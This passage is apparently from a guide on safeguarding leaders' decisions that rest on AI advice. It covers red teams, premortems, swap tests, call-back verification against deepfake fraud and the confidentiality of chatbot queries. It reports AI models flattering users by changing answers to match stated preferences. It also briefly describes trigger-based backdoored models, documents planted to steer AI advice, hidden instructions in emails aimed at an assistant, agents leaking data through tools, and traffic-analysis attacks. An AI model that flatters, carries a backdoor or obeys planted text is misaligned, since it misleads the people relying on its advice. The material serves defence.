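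A separate reporting line keeps planners from softening a red team's criticism. A 2016 note from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommends keeping red teams "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staff, with different people approving each group's work. In Britain, a challenge office gave independent advice directly to the defence secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post.

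When the plan rests on AI advice, the red team also needs its own AI system and files, just as an AI critic does.

### A correct warning that changed nothing

In 2012 and 2013, Alexandra Gerber served on the red team of US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East. Gerber (2026) recounts in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that the command based its plans on the assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

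The planners acknowledged the alternatives but struggled to work them into the plans. They had no clear process for writing a contingency plan without an order, no incentive to complicate their work, and no duty to show the alternatives to the decision-makers. This account comes from a team member, who doesn't say how many of the team's other warnings proved wrong. But it shows how a red team can have staff, time and access and still fail because no one is required to consider its findings.

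Gerber proposes requiring commanders to hear the findings and planners to write down why they reject them. American intelligence agencies have had a similar rule since 2015, when a revised directive required them to state core assumptions, present credible alternatives and explain why they set those aside.

Successes are harder to document, as with any preventive procedure. *Maximize Your Returns*, a US Army War College article, concludes from doctrine, historical cases and interviews that trained red-team members improve missions. This evidence can't show how the same missions would have gone without those members.

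### Premortems

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein explains that he wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up during planning. Collins summarises the steps in *The premortem*.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
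3. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally leave out from politeness.
4. Members read out one reason each in turn, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

The UK Ministry of Defence adds a useful step, in which the team asks what led to each cause of failure and keeps asking until it reaches a decision someone can still change. In the earlier carton example, the company lost money because it bought too few cartons, which happened because its largest customer left. That departure led to a loss because the board had signed a five-year contract before the customer renewed. The board can still choose to wait for the renewal before it signs.

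Klein's best example comes from a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent said the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and the project succeeded. Klein was promoting the method, so the example is favourable rather than typical.

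Klein also cites a 1989 experiment as showing that people who imagine an event has already happened are 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out that the experimenters counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

A 2016 experiment that Collins describes is stronger evidence. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo and suggest changes. Expert judges, who did not know which technique each team had used, found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams. The premortem teams also suggested better changes and were more likely to spot the surprises that had occurred in the real project.

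Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017) reports a field test with 52 army cadets, who committed fewer fouls in their exercises after premortems than after a standard military review, without spending longer on planning. In one of the thesis's other experiments, people who did a premortem came up with more reasons for failure than people who did the simpler exercise of considering the worst case, but in another the two groups came up with about the same number.

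Premortems also make people less confident in a plan. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, confidence in a pandemic lockdown plan fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar fall among 53 students. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident or if it leads them to fix something. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) studied 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence but made them blame more of their imagined failures on things like luck and the weather, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Tracing each cause back to a decision, as the British ministry recommends, might help, but these experiments did not test it.

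A team can also run a premortem on the AI briefing. The leader says, "We followed this briefing, and it turned out to be badly wrong. What was wrong with it?" Members then have permission to doubt a document the chief executive may already have praised.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for choosing between explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter analysts' habit of seeking evidence for the explanation they already favour. In the British handbook, the steps are roughly as follows.

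1. List as many explanations as practical, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the important evidence, including anything that should exist if an explanation were true but is missing.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side.
4. Mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.
5. Rank the explanations, putting the one with the fewest inconsistencies first.
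6. Check how the ranking would change if a key piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report all the explanations, including the weak ones.

Suppose an AI system recommended supplier A last month and now recommends supplier B. Staff want to know why.

| Evidence | Genuine new facts | Random variation | Planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system picks B in 19 of 20 new conversations | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
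| Neither supplier reports any change in price or quality | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The system picks A again when staff remove a recently added file | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The planted-document explanation ranks first, so staff should find out who added the file. But ACH doesn't account for how common each explanation is. This list also omits the possibility that the file contains an honest mistake, which may be much more common than a planted document.

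Another weakness of the scoring is that it can ignore supporting evidence. In a version that grades evidence from −2 to +2, analysts add up only the negative scores, so an explanation with four pieces of strong support and one strong inconsistency ranks below one with almost no support and one mild inconsistency.

Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been discouraging. One trial randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use ACH, in which they had just been trained, or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, based on the tribes' sizes and 12 facts such as age and language. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Both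 differences could be due to chance, but neither is evidence that ACH helped.

Analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were much better at judging which facts were informative, but this did not make their estimates more accurate. About 80% of the other group drew a similar table without being told to, so the trial is better evidence about ACH's scoring than about the value of a table.

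Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted estimates brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people.

Most earlier tests of ACH used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate, but a briefing may contain falsehoods. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) used evidence of varying reliability in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, and ACH still gave no advantage. In another experiment, with 191 law students, those trained in ACH were no better at seeking evidence against a suspect's guilt than those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups already looked mainly for such evidence, so ACH had little bias to correct.

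Asking structured questions about AI-written plans has not yet shown a clear benefit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts, some of which contained deliberate errors. Those who first looked for hidden assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who considered "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who did neither exercise, and the assumption group was less accurate in an analysis that adjusted for individual differences.

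### Swap tests

A red team can test AI advice more directly with swap tests, which change a detail that should not affect the answer. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh that the research group AlgorithmWatch published in 2026, recommends changing the user's stated concern or audience. It also recommends changing the supposed source of an argument while keeping the argument the same.

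In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models for sycophancy. They asked each model 30 times per topic whether an everyday choice was good or bad, and kept the topics on which it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. They then started new conversations in which the user stated the opposite preference. The models reversed their position between 5% and 56% of the time, and more capable models generally reversed less often. Across all the models, reversals were more common on workplace topics (32%) than on health (13%).

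A reversal is hard to recognise from the answer alone. When the researchers told the models not to mention the user's preference, their best trained detector was right about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A leader reading one polished briefing is unlikely to do much better, so comparing answers is worth the effort.

Telling a model not to flatter is not a reliable substitute for these methods. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that this instruction reduced sycophancy in some models and increased it in others. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better, bringing sycophancy close to zero in most of the six models. Those tests used yes-or-no answers, so this approach may work less well on a long briefing.

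*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested source swaps by having four models judge 4,800 statements attributed to different authors or to none. The models agreed less with the same statements when told that the author was Chinese. A ministry that asks a chatbot to assess foreign research could get an answer slanted in the same way.

### A worked example

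Suppose a transport minister likes the idea of a congestion charge, and an AI briefing recommends one. An aide knows that the original question mentioned the minister's preference. To find out whether that mattered, the aide writes a neutral version:

> Using only the attached file, rank three ways to reduce rush-hour traffic in the city centre: a congestion charge, more buses, or no change. Explain your first choice in two sentences.

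A second version adds "The minister favours a congestion charge," and a third adds "The minister favours more buses." The aide turns off the system's memory and runs each version 20 times, always in a new conversation with the same file and settings. The results are invented for illustration.

| Version of the question | Charge ranked first | Buses ranked first | No change ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
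| No stated preference | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Minister favours the charge | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Minister favours buses | 6 | 13 | 1 |

The neutral row shows how much the answer varies from run to run. With only one run of each version, the aide could easily have mistaken that variation for sycophancy. The other two rows differ by 12 runs out of 20, or 60 percentage points. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

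The aide then tests the source. The file contains a study, by a foreign university, which found that a charge cut traffic. The aide makes one copy that credits a domestic university and another with no author, and asks the model to rate the evidence 20 times for each copy. If the average ratings are close, the label probably isn't affecting the advice. The minister receives this note:

> The AI system tends to favour whichever option we say you prefer. When we stated no preference, it chose the charge in 12 of 20 runs. We have set its ranking aside and are checking its main claim, that a charge would cut rush-hour traffic by 15–25%.

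A swap test should not change the goal. In an example from Helming and Marsh, a chatbot recommends a congestion charge when asked for the best approach and public transport when asked to limit costs for low-income commuters. The second question gives it a new objective, so a good adviser might change their answer too. The comparison helps show what the chatbot took "best" to mean, but it is not evidence of sycophancy.

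### Missing options and decisive claims

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists the omission of concerns and alternatives as a form of sycophancy. The aide can look for omissions by comparing the drawbacks listed in each version of the swap test, but this won't reveal an option missing from every version.

To find those, staff need a list that the AI system did not influence. In Helming and Marsh's example, an official lists the affected groups and their interests before opening the chatbot, and marks anything added afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests listing everyone who could affect the plan or be affected by it, then rating how important each one is and how much they support the plan. The aide could call two or three of the important opponents and ask what they would do instead. A delivery company might suggest moving deliveries to the night, an option the briefing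 never considered.

Tracing every claim to its source would take too long, so the red team starts with those that could reverse the recommendation. Suppose the charge would cost 30 million euros a year to run, and each 1% cut in traffic is worth 2.5 million. The charge pays for itself only if traffic falls by at least 12%. The red team would therefore start with the briefing's claim of a 15–25% cut, because if the true figure were 10%, the charge would cost more than it is worth.

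Staff should read the original study rather than an article about it. They can check whether the briefing quotes it accurately, who funded the study, how high the charge was, and whether traffic later returned.

### What these tests miss

Swap tests are best at catching sycophancy, framing effects and bias against particular sources. They can miss a slant that stays the same whatever is swapped. A model that recommends the congestion charge whatever the minister prefers will pass the preference test, even if its recommendation is based on a false study that someone planted in the file. Tracing the claims may expose the study, and the independent list may reveal options the model always leaves out.

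Manipulation is harder to find when only a rare trigger activates it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. An adversary could similarly make a system behave normally unless a question mentions a certain company and a contract above a certain size.

If a trigger appears in one test question in 1,000, 100 random tests have only about a 10% chance of including it. The red team would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a company name that staff replace with an invented one, no number of tests will find it. Including the real question, names and figures in some of the tests is therefore safer, provided the system is secure enough to receive them. Even then, the manipulation may affect every version of the question equally, so staff also need a model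 from another provider and evidence that neither model supplied.

### Cost and capture

A swap test like the aide's could take an afternoon. A six-person red team working for two weeks uses 60 person-days, which only a major decision is likely to justify. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that formal teams can be too slow and expensive, and the 2021 edition of its handbook puts more emphasis on quick techniques that ordinary staff can use.

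The greater danger is a red team that exists mainly to give a decision credibility. Gerber cites a 2024 study that found organisations sometimes use red teaming "for optics". The British ministry warns that leaders may pay lip service to a red team's findings, or use the team for "hatchet jobs" on plans they dislike.

Suppose 70% of the plans that reach a board are sound. A competent red team objects to 80% of the unsound plans and 20% of the sound ones. If it raises no objection, the chance that the plan is sound rises to

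(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%

If a plan has a 70% chance of being sound before review, it has the same chance after a red team of loyalists approves it, because that team approves everything. A board that trusts the team will act as though the chance were 90%, and will approve unsound plans about three times as often as it expects.

The board can make a red team harder to capture by having someone other than the plan's owner choose its members and set its question. The red team should start before the chief executive announces a preference, and its report should go to every director unedited. The company secretary can also count how often red teams object and how often a plan changes as a result. If a team has reviewed 20 major plans and never raised a serious objection, the board should find out who picked its members and what they were allowed to examine.

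## Verifying messages through a second channel

A message that seems to come from the chief executive can demand a payment within the hour. Staff can check it by out-of-band verification, which uses a second channel that the sender did not supply and usually means phoning the supposed sender. Nobody has to notice that a voice or an email is fake, but the check only works if staff make the call even when someone powerful seems to be telling them not to.

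### How a call-back works

Suppose a finance officer gets a video call from the chief executive, who wants the company to send 3 million euros to a new supplier today. A call-back would go roughly like this.

1. The officer checks the request against a written list of triggers, such as a first payment to a new account, a change in a supplier's bank details, a password reset or a change in who can approve payments. A cabinet or board could add the release of confidential documents and any order that reverses a recorded decision.
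2. The officer hangs up, however genuine the caller seemed.
3. The officer looks up the chief executive's number in a directory that the company drew up beforehand and that few people can edit. The officer then makes the call or, better, asks a colleague who has not heard the caller's story to make it.
4. Whoever calls asks an open question, such as "What have you asked us to pay today?" A busy executive might say yes to "Did you approve the supplier payment?" without thinking. The same person then confirms the account number with the supplier, again using a number already on file.
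5. If the chief executive doesn't answer, the payment waits. A deputy named in the rules can approve it on their own authority but can't vouch for the chief executive's message.

The type of request triggers the call, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Staff also note in the decision record who called whom and when.

The core of this procedure comes from expert recommendations, not experiments. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, and Sreedharan (2026), in *Deepfake Voice Calls*, both recommend calling back on a number already on file, and both write for firms that sell security advice. Heaton adds that nobody should get into trouble for the delay that calling back causes.

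A call-back confirms who sent a message, but not whether its content is sound. If the real finance director passes on a manipulated AI forecast in good faith, the director will truthfully confirm having sent it.

### A fraud that supplied its own second channel

In November 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three men of taking about $129 million from companies by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. The US Department of Justice announced the case in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations, and Heaton reports that lawyers for one of the men deny the charges.

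Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes the method from the indictment. An employee with authority over large payments received an email about a confidential deal, apparently from the chief executive. The group then tried to get the employee on a call with a cloned voice and sometimes a cloned face. The fake chief executive sent the employee to an outside lawyer, played by an accomplice who usually used the name of a real attorney at a real firm. This accomplice eventually explained where to wire the money.

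The fake chief executive had supplied the lawyer, so speaking to the lawyer verified nothing, though an employee who spoke to both might have felt that two independent sources had confirmed the deal. Calling the law firm's switchboard on a number from its website would have reached the real attorney.

The group had also prepared for employees who wanted to ask a colleague. A handwritten script stressed confidentiality. If an employee asked who else had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the scripted reply was that nobody had yet and that the chief executive had expected the question. Heaton's answer to this tactic is a written rule that no deal is too confidential for the normal payment checks, since a genuine director can tell the second approver about it.

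The group allegedly tried to get about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank by deceiving an employee into authorising a wire, but the bank's back office stopped it. About a month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same method. The indictment does not include the back office's reason for stepping in, so it is unclear whether a call-back saved the money. Still, the case shows the value of letting someone who was not on the call hold a payment after an authorised person has approved it.

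Staff should hang up and dial the number themselves because callers can fake their identity. In *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes*, the FBI (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. The scammers often made a real agency's number appear on the victim's phone and used the names of its actual employees, so neither a familiar number nor a name that checks out online proves who is calling. Some scammers also kept victims on the line for the whole fraud, which prevented them from calling the agency back. These victims were members of the public, but the same tactics would work on a minister's private office.

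### Why looking and listening is not enough

The most recent meta-analysis of human deepfake detection covers still images of faces. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants. People were right 56.1% of the time, slightly better than guessing, and they judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve it. Results varied considerably between studies.

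Detection rates for audio are more relevant to phone calls. Ceartas, which has a commercial interest in the subject, cites a meta-analysis in which people recognised 62% of fake audio clips and 70% of genuine ones. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) report experiments in which people had more trouble spotting deepfakes of political speeches when advanced speech software produced the voice than when an actor did.

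Some tests have had much better results. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people watching five-second videos caught about 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the videos they called fake really were. But they still missed more than a quarter of the fakes, and people in a detection test are looking for fakes, unlike a finance officer answering the phone.

The rarity of fraud makes a listener's suspicion even less useful. Suppose 1 urgent request in 1,000 is fake, and a listener flags 60% of fake calls but also 40% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake and 99,900 are genuine. The listener flags 60 fakes and 39,960 genuine calls, so the chance that a flagged call is fake is

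60 / (60 + 39,960) = 0.15%

Before the listener heard the call, the chance was 0.10%. The table repeats the calculation with the audio and video results. The last row assumes that half the videos in that test were fake.

| Listener or viewer | Fakes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Chance that a flagged call is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60% | 40% | 0.15% |
| Average results for audio | 62% | 30% | 0.21% |
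| Good results for short videos | 71% | 0.8% | 8% |

If a company called back only when the listener in the first row was suspicious, it would still make about 400 calls for every 1,000 requests and would miss 40% of the fakes. Calling back every time takes two and a half times as many calls, but it doesn't depend on whether the listener can detect a fake.

Call-backs cost little. If each takes ten minutes, 1,000 of them take 167 hours, or about 10,000 euros of staff time at 60 euros an hour. The six losses that prosecutors itemised in the $129 million case average about $5.3 million, based on the total in Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Those frauds succeeded and may be unusually large, but preventing a much smaller one each year would still pay for the calls. Call-backs also delay genuine requests, which could be serious in a military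 or medical emergency. Teams that handle emergencies need a faster method, agreed beforehand.

### Call-backs, shared phrases, two approvers and signatures

Four methods can confirm a request, and each has its own weak point.

| Method | How it works | Where it fails | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Staff phone the supposed sender on a number already on file | Someone has changed the directory or redirected the phone | Restrict who can edit the directory, and confirm changes in person |
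| Shared phrase | The caller must give a phrase that the team agreed in person | Someone overhears it, writes it down or gives it away to an impostor | Never prompt the caller, and replace the phrase after each use |
| Two-person approval | Two named people must each approve the request | The second person relies on the first person's check | Have the second person make a separate call-back |
| Cryptographic signature | Software checks that the sender's secret key signed the message | Someone steals the key or gets access to an unlocked device | Keep the key on a separate device that requires a PIN |

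A shared phrase is the fastest of these methods, so it is useful in an emergency, but it is easy to expose by accident. An employee who asks "Is the phrase still 'copper kettle'?" reveals it to a possible impostor. An AI note-taker could also store the phrase in a transcript that many people can read.

How much a second approver helps depends on whether they check the request independently, as with several advisers. Suppose an impostor can fool each approver 20% of the time. If both check independently, the fraud succeeds 4% of the time. If the second approver signs without checking in half of all cases, the fraud succeeds 12% of the time. One of the two approvers should therefore be someone who did not take the original request, as Heaton recommends.

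Signatures need more preparation because the executive's device must hold a secret key and colleagues' devices must hold the matching public key. When the executive sends an instruction, the software uses the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text. The recipient's software uses the public key to check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed the text, even by one digit in an account number.

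A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not that the executive read or understood the message. Signatures also offer no protection if staff accept an unsigned request from an executive who says they have lost their phone. Staff should call the executive back or meet them in person before anyone registers a new key.

### Do people follow the procedure?

Field trials of phishing training give some idea of how people respond to deceptive messages at work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed an eight-month randomised trial in which a large American health organisation sent ten different simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who clicked a link saw training material or, in the control group, an error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%.

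The wording of the email mattered far more. The least tempting emails fooled 1–2% of recipients, and the most tempting fooled about 30%. Over 56% of employees clicked on at least one link during the trial. Few learned much from their mistakes, since more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

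Other studies are more encouraging. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth and Dubniczky, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations and reported that training halved successful attacks within six months. Ho and colleagues point out that successful attacks can also fall over time because the phishing emails are weaker, so a study needs an untrained control group to rule this out. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field experiment with 355 university students and staff. In that experiment, mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about a request, worked better than teaching them more rules.

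All these trials measured responses to suspicious emails, not whether people made a required phone call. They still suggest that a company should not rely on employees to remember the rule. It would be safer for the payment system to block a transfer to a new account until a second person has entered the details of the call-back.

Deference to authority can also keep people from verifying a message. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as an unfamiliar doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. Hospital rules prohibited telephone orders, but 21 of the nurses were about to obey when the researchers stopped them. Rank and Jacobson tried a similar experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Either change could explain the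 difference, but the result is a good reason to distrust any caller who forbids an employee to consult anyone.

People also seem to defer to authority in email. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) examined nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees and found that people were more likely to click when an email invoked authority. Impersonators usually add urgency, and time pressure made people less accurate on Shaw and Nave's puzzles. A leader can counter the effects of authority and urgency by following the call-back procedure like everyone else and thanking any employee who insists on it.

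Heaton cites the banking trade body UK Finance, which put British losses from chief executive impersonation at £3.3 million in the first half of 2026. Invoice and mandate fraud, in which someone persuades a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed, cost £18.7 million. These totals don't show how much a call-back saves, because they don't separate victims who skipped a call-back from those who had no such rule. They do suggest that a routine change of bank details deserves a call as much as a dramatic request from a chief executive.

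A company can measure compliance by sending realistic test requests and counting how often staff call back to verify them, but a small number of tests proves little. Staff who pass 20 tests in a row could still be failing about one time in seven, because a team with that failure rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time.

### AI assistants that summarise messages

An AI assistant that reads a leader's messages can make a forgery harder to notice. Suppose a forger emails a minister from an address that differs by one letter from that of the ministry's most senior official. The minister never opens the email, but sees this in the assistant's morning summary:

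> Two items need your approval today. The permanent secretary asks you to clear an emergency payment of 2 million euros to a new flood contractor by 4 pm. The press office needs your quote for the school opening.

The summary reports the request accurately, but it leaves out the misspelled address and presents the claimed sender as the real one. The forger didn't need to hide instructions for the assistant in the email, although doing so could make the summary even more misleading.

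The minister replies "Approve both", and the assistant sends the approval from the minister's account. The finance team follows its procedure and phones the minister, who truthfully confirms the payment. The money still goes to the forger, because nobody has called the permanent secretary.

Staff therefore need to trace a request back to the person who supposedly made it. In this case the finance team should ask the minister, "Who asked you for this?" and then call that person too. The minister's office can also set limits on the assistant. These follow from the logic of call-backs rather than from experiments:

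- For any request on the trigger list, the assistant shows the original message and the full address instead of a summary.
- It writes "an email claiming to be from the permanent secretary" until someone has verified the sender.
- It can draft an approval but can't send or sign one.
- It can't edit the directory that staff use for call-backs.

A fixed filter should pick out these messages before the assistant reads them, for example by looking for bank details or an address that is not in the directory, because the assistant might miss a request with unusual wording. The filter will miss some too, so the payment system still needs its own block.

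Asking the assistant whether the email is genuine does not count as a second channel, because it has only the same email and perhaps a contact list that someone could have altered. A second assistant that reads the same inbox adds little for the same reason. If an AI system answers the permanent secretary's phone, the caller has to insist on speaking to the permanent secretary.

The same check is useful for AI briefings that report what someone has said or promised. If a decision depends on a briefing's claim that a neighbouring country's finance minister will support a joint loan, an official should call that country's finance ministry on a number already on file.

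## Keeping leaders' questions to AI systems confidential

A leader's questions to an AI system can reveal what the leader intends to do, what worries them and when they have to decide, often before anyone has written any of it down. Courts have obtained large numbers of chat logs, and researchers have inferred the topics of encrypted chats without reading them. There seems to be no publicly documented case of an intelligence service exploiting a leader's questions.

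### Five questions that disclose an acquisition

A lawyer's search history can reveal the strategy and weak points of a case, as Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) notes. A chatbot history can reveal more, because people explain their problems to a chatbot in full sentences. *ChatGPT and large language models*, a 2023 blog post by David C and Paul J for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that a question can be sensitive because of who asks it and when, such as a chief executive asking how best to lay off an employee. It also warns that separate questions from the same login can reveal more when combined.

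Suppose the chief executive of a Dutch shipping company asks a chatbot five questions in ten days, and someone else gets to read them.

| Question | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| Which European firms make refrigerated containers and have sales of 100 to 200 million euros? | The company is interested in one or more of 12 firms |
| What do families worry about when they sell a business they have owned for generations? | It wants to buy a family firm, and only four of the 12 are family firms |
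| What rights do Danish employees have when their company changes owner? | Only one of the four is Danish |
| What is the yearly interest on a loan of 180 million euros at 6%? | It may borrow 180 million euros |
| Which days in the second week of March are bad for a press conference in Copenhagen? | It hopes to announce the deal that week |

None of the questions names the target. The shipping company's published accounts show 40 million euros in cash, so the seller can estimate the company's reservation price, the most it would pay, at about 220 million. If the chief executive had hoped to pay 190 million and the seller now holds out for 210 million, the leak has cost the company 20 million euros. The seller also knows the deadline and can stall until early March. The estimate could be wrong, since companies price loans they never take, but even a rough estimate helps the seller negotiate.

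The timing of a leader's question can matter even more in government. In December 2025, President Trump reportedly asked Grok about Maduro's capture, weeks before American forces seized Maduro. Anyone who saw the question would have had an early hint that Trump was considering the operation. Two congressmen later asked the White House whether outside companies could access such conversations, according to The Korea Times.

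### How leaked questions could help a manipulator

A manipulator can also learn from questions which argument is likely to work. The question about interest suggests that the chief executive is worried about debt. The seller could commission a report forecasting lower interest rates and put it where the company's AI system is likely to find it. Without the leak, the seller would have to guess whether debt, staff or something else was holding the buyer back.

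Leaked questions could also help an adversary choose a target. A minister's chat history would probably show which decisions were the biggest and when each was due. An impersonator who knew about a secret deal could make a much more convincing phone call about it.

The risk of tailored manipulation is an inference. No published study seems to have tested whether manipulation based on a person's leaked questions works better than untargeted manipulation.

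### Who can see a question

A question passes through several places between the leader's device and the AI system, and different people can see it at each.

| Place | Who could see the question | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Device and browser | Anyone who unlocks or seizes the device, makers of browser extensions, the employer's IT staff | Often the full text and the chat history |
| Network | The internet provider, a government working through it, other people on the same Wi-Fi | Which service the leader uses, when, and sometimes the topic |
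| Provider | Staff and contractors who review chats | The full text |
| Stored logs and memory | Anyone who gets into the account or the provider's storage | Past questions, files and notes about the user |
| Connected tools | Companies that run the search, email or calendar tools | Whatever the AI system sends them |

Courts, governments and intruders can get leaders' questions from any of these places. The device is easy to overlook, but in court cases that The Washington Post reviewed, chatbot transcripts often came from searches of users' own devices, the Daily Herald reports. Employers can see some activity too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI tools inside companies, describes monitoring software that records which program on a computer looked up an AI service's address.

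People at the AI provider read some chats. OpenAI's reviewers report a user to the police if a chat indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court*. Questions about a merger are unlikely to attract a reviewer's attention, but a defence minister's questions about weapons might.

An AI provider stores more than chats. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, credentials, memories and searches among what users entrust to it. David C and Paul J warned that intruders might steal stored queries, that someone might publish them by accident, and that a company with different privacy standards might buy the provider.

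*Silent Egress* (2026) showed that an AI agent can send sensitive data to an outsider through its connected tools without any sign of this in its written answer. Staff would have to monitor network traffic to catch the leak.

Leaders sometimes give AI systems sensitive documents as well as questions. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. He had an exception to use ChatGPT when other employees could not. The files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated security warnings, according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. The warnings came too late to keep the files from reaching OpenAI. The Department of Homeland Security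 looked into whether the uploads had harmed government security, and Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala about Politico's report.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as they generate it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its size or arrival time, and the pattern of sizes and times varies with the subject. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) says an internet provider working with a government, or someone on the same Wi-Fi, could record this pattern.

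In *Whisper Leak*, the research paper behind that post, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much an observer could learn. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained software to recognise the money-laundering chats from the traffic alone. They then projected the results to a network where one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 of the models, the software could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms.

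That projection is less certain than it sounds because the test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model. Software that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000. Among 100,000 unrelated conversations and ten about money laundering, it would then flag 25 unrelated conversations and two about money laundering, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the extrapolation, though they expect attackers with more data to do better.

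OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random-length padding to their answers. In a test on one model, padding lowered the attack software's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or, who both work at Microsoft, think the attack is probably no longer practical against padded answers with current techniques. An organisation that builds its own interface could also have the provider send each answer whole, which would remove most of the pattern.

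A newer experiment suggests that encrypted traffic from teams of AI agents may reveal more than traffic from a single chat. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded both kinds of traffic and used software to infer what each contained. For single chats, the software was right 76.7% of the time about which of six kinds of question the user had asked, compared with 17% for guessing. For teams of agents, it was right up to 90.7% of the time about which of ten tasks they were doing, such as bargaining or contract analysis. The researchers ran small models in a laboratory, and the software chose only among tasks it had trained on, so an observer of real traffic would probably do worse.

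*Detecting Shadow AI* points out further obstacles. An observer needs access to the network path and separate training for each provider, and cannot tell which person on a shared network asked the question. The last obstacle disappears when a minister works alone at home.

### Chat logs in court

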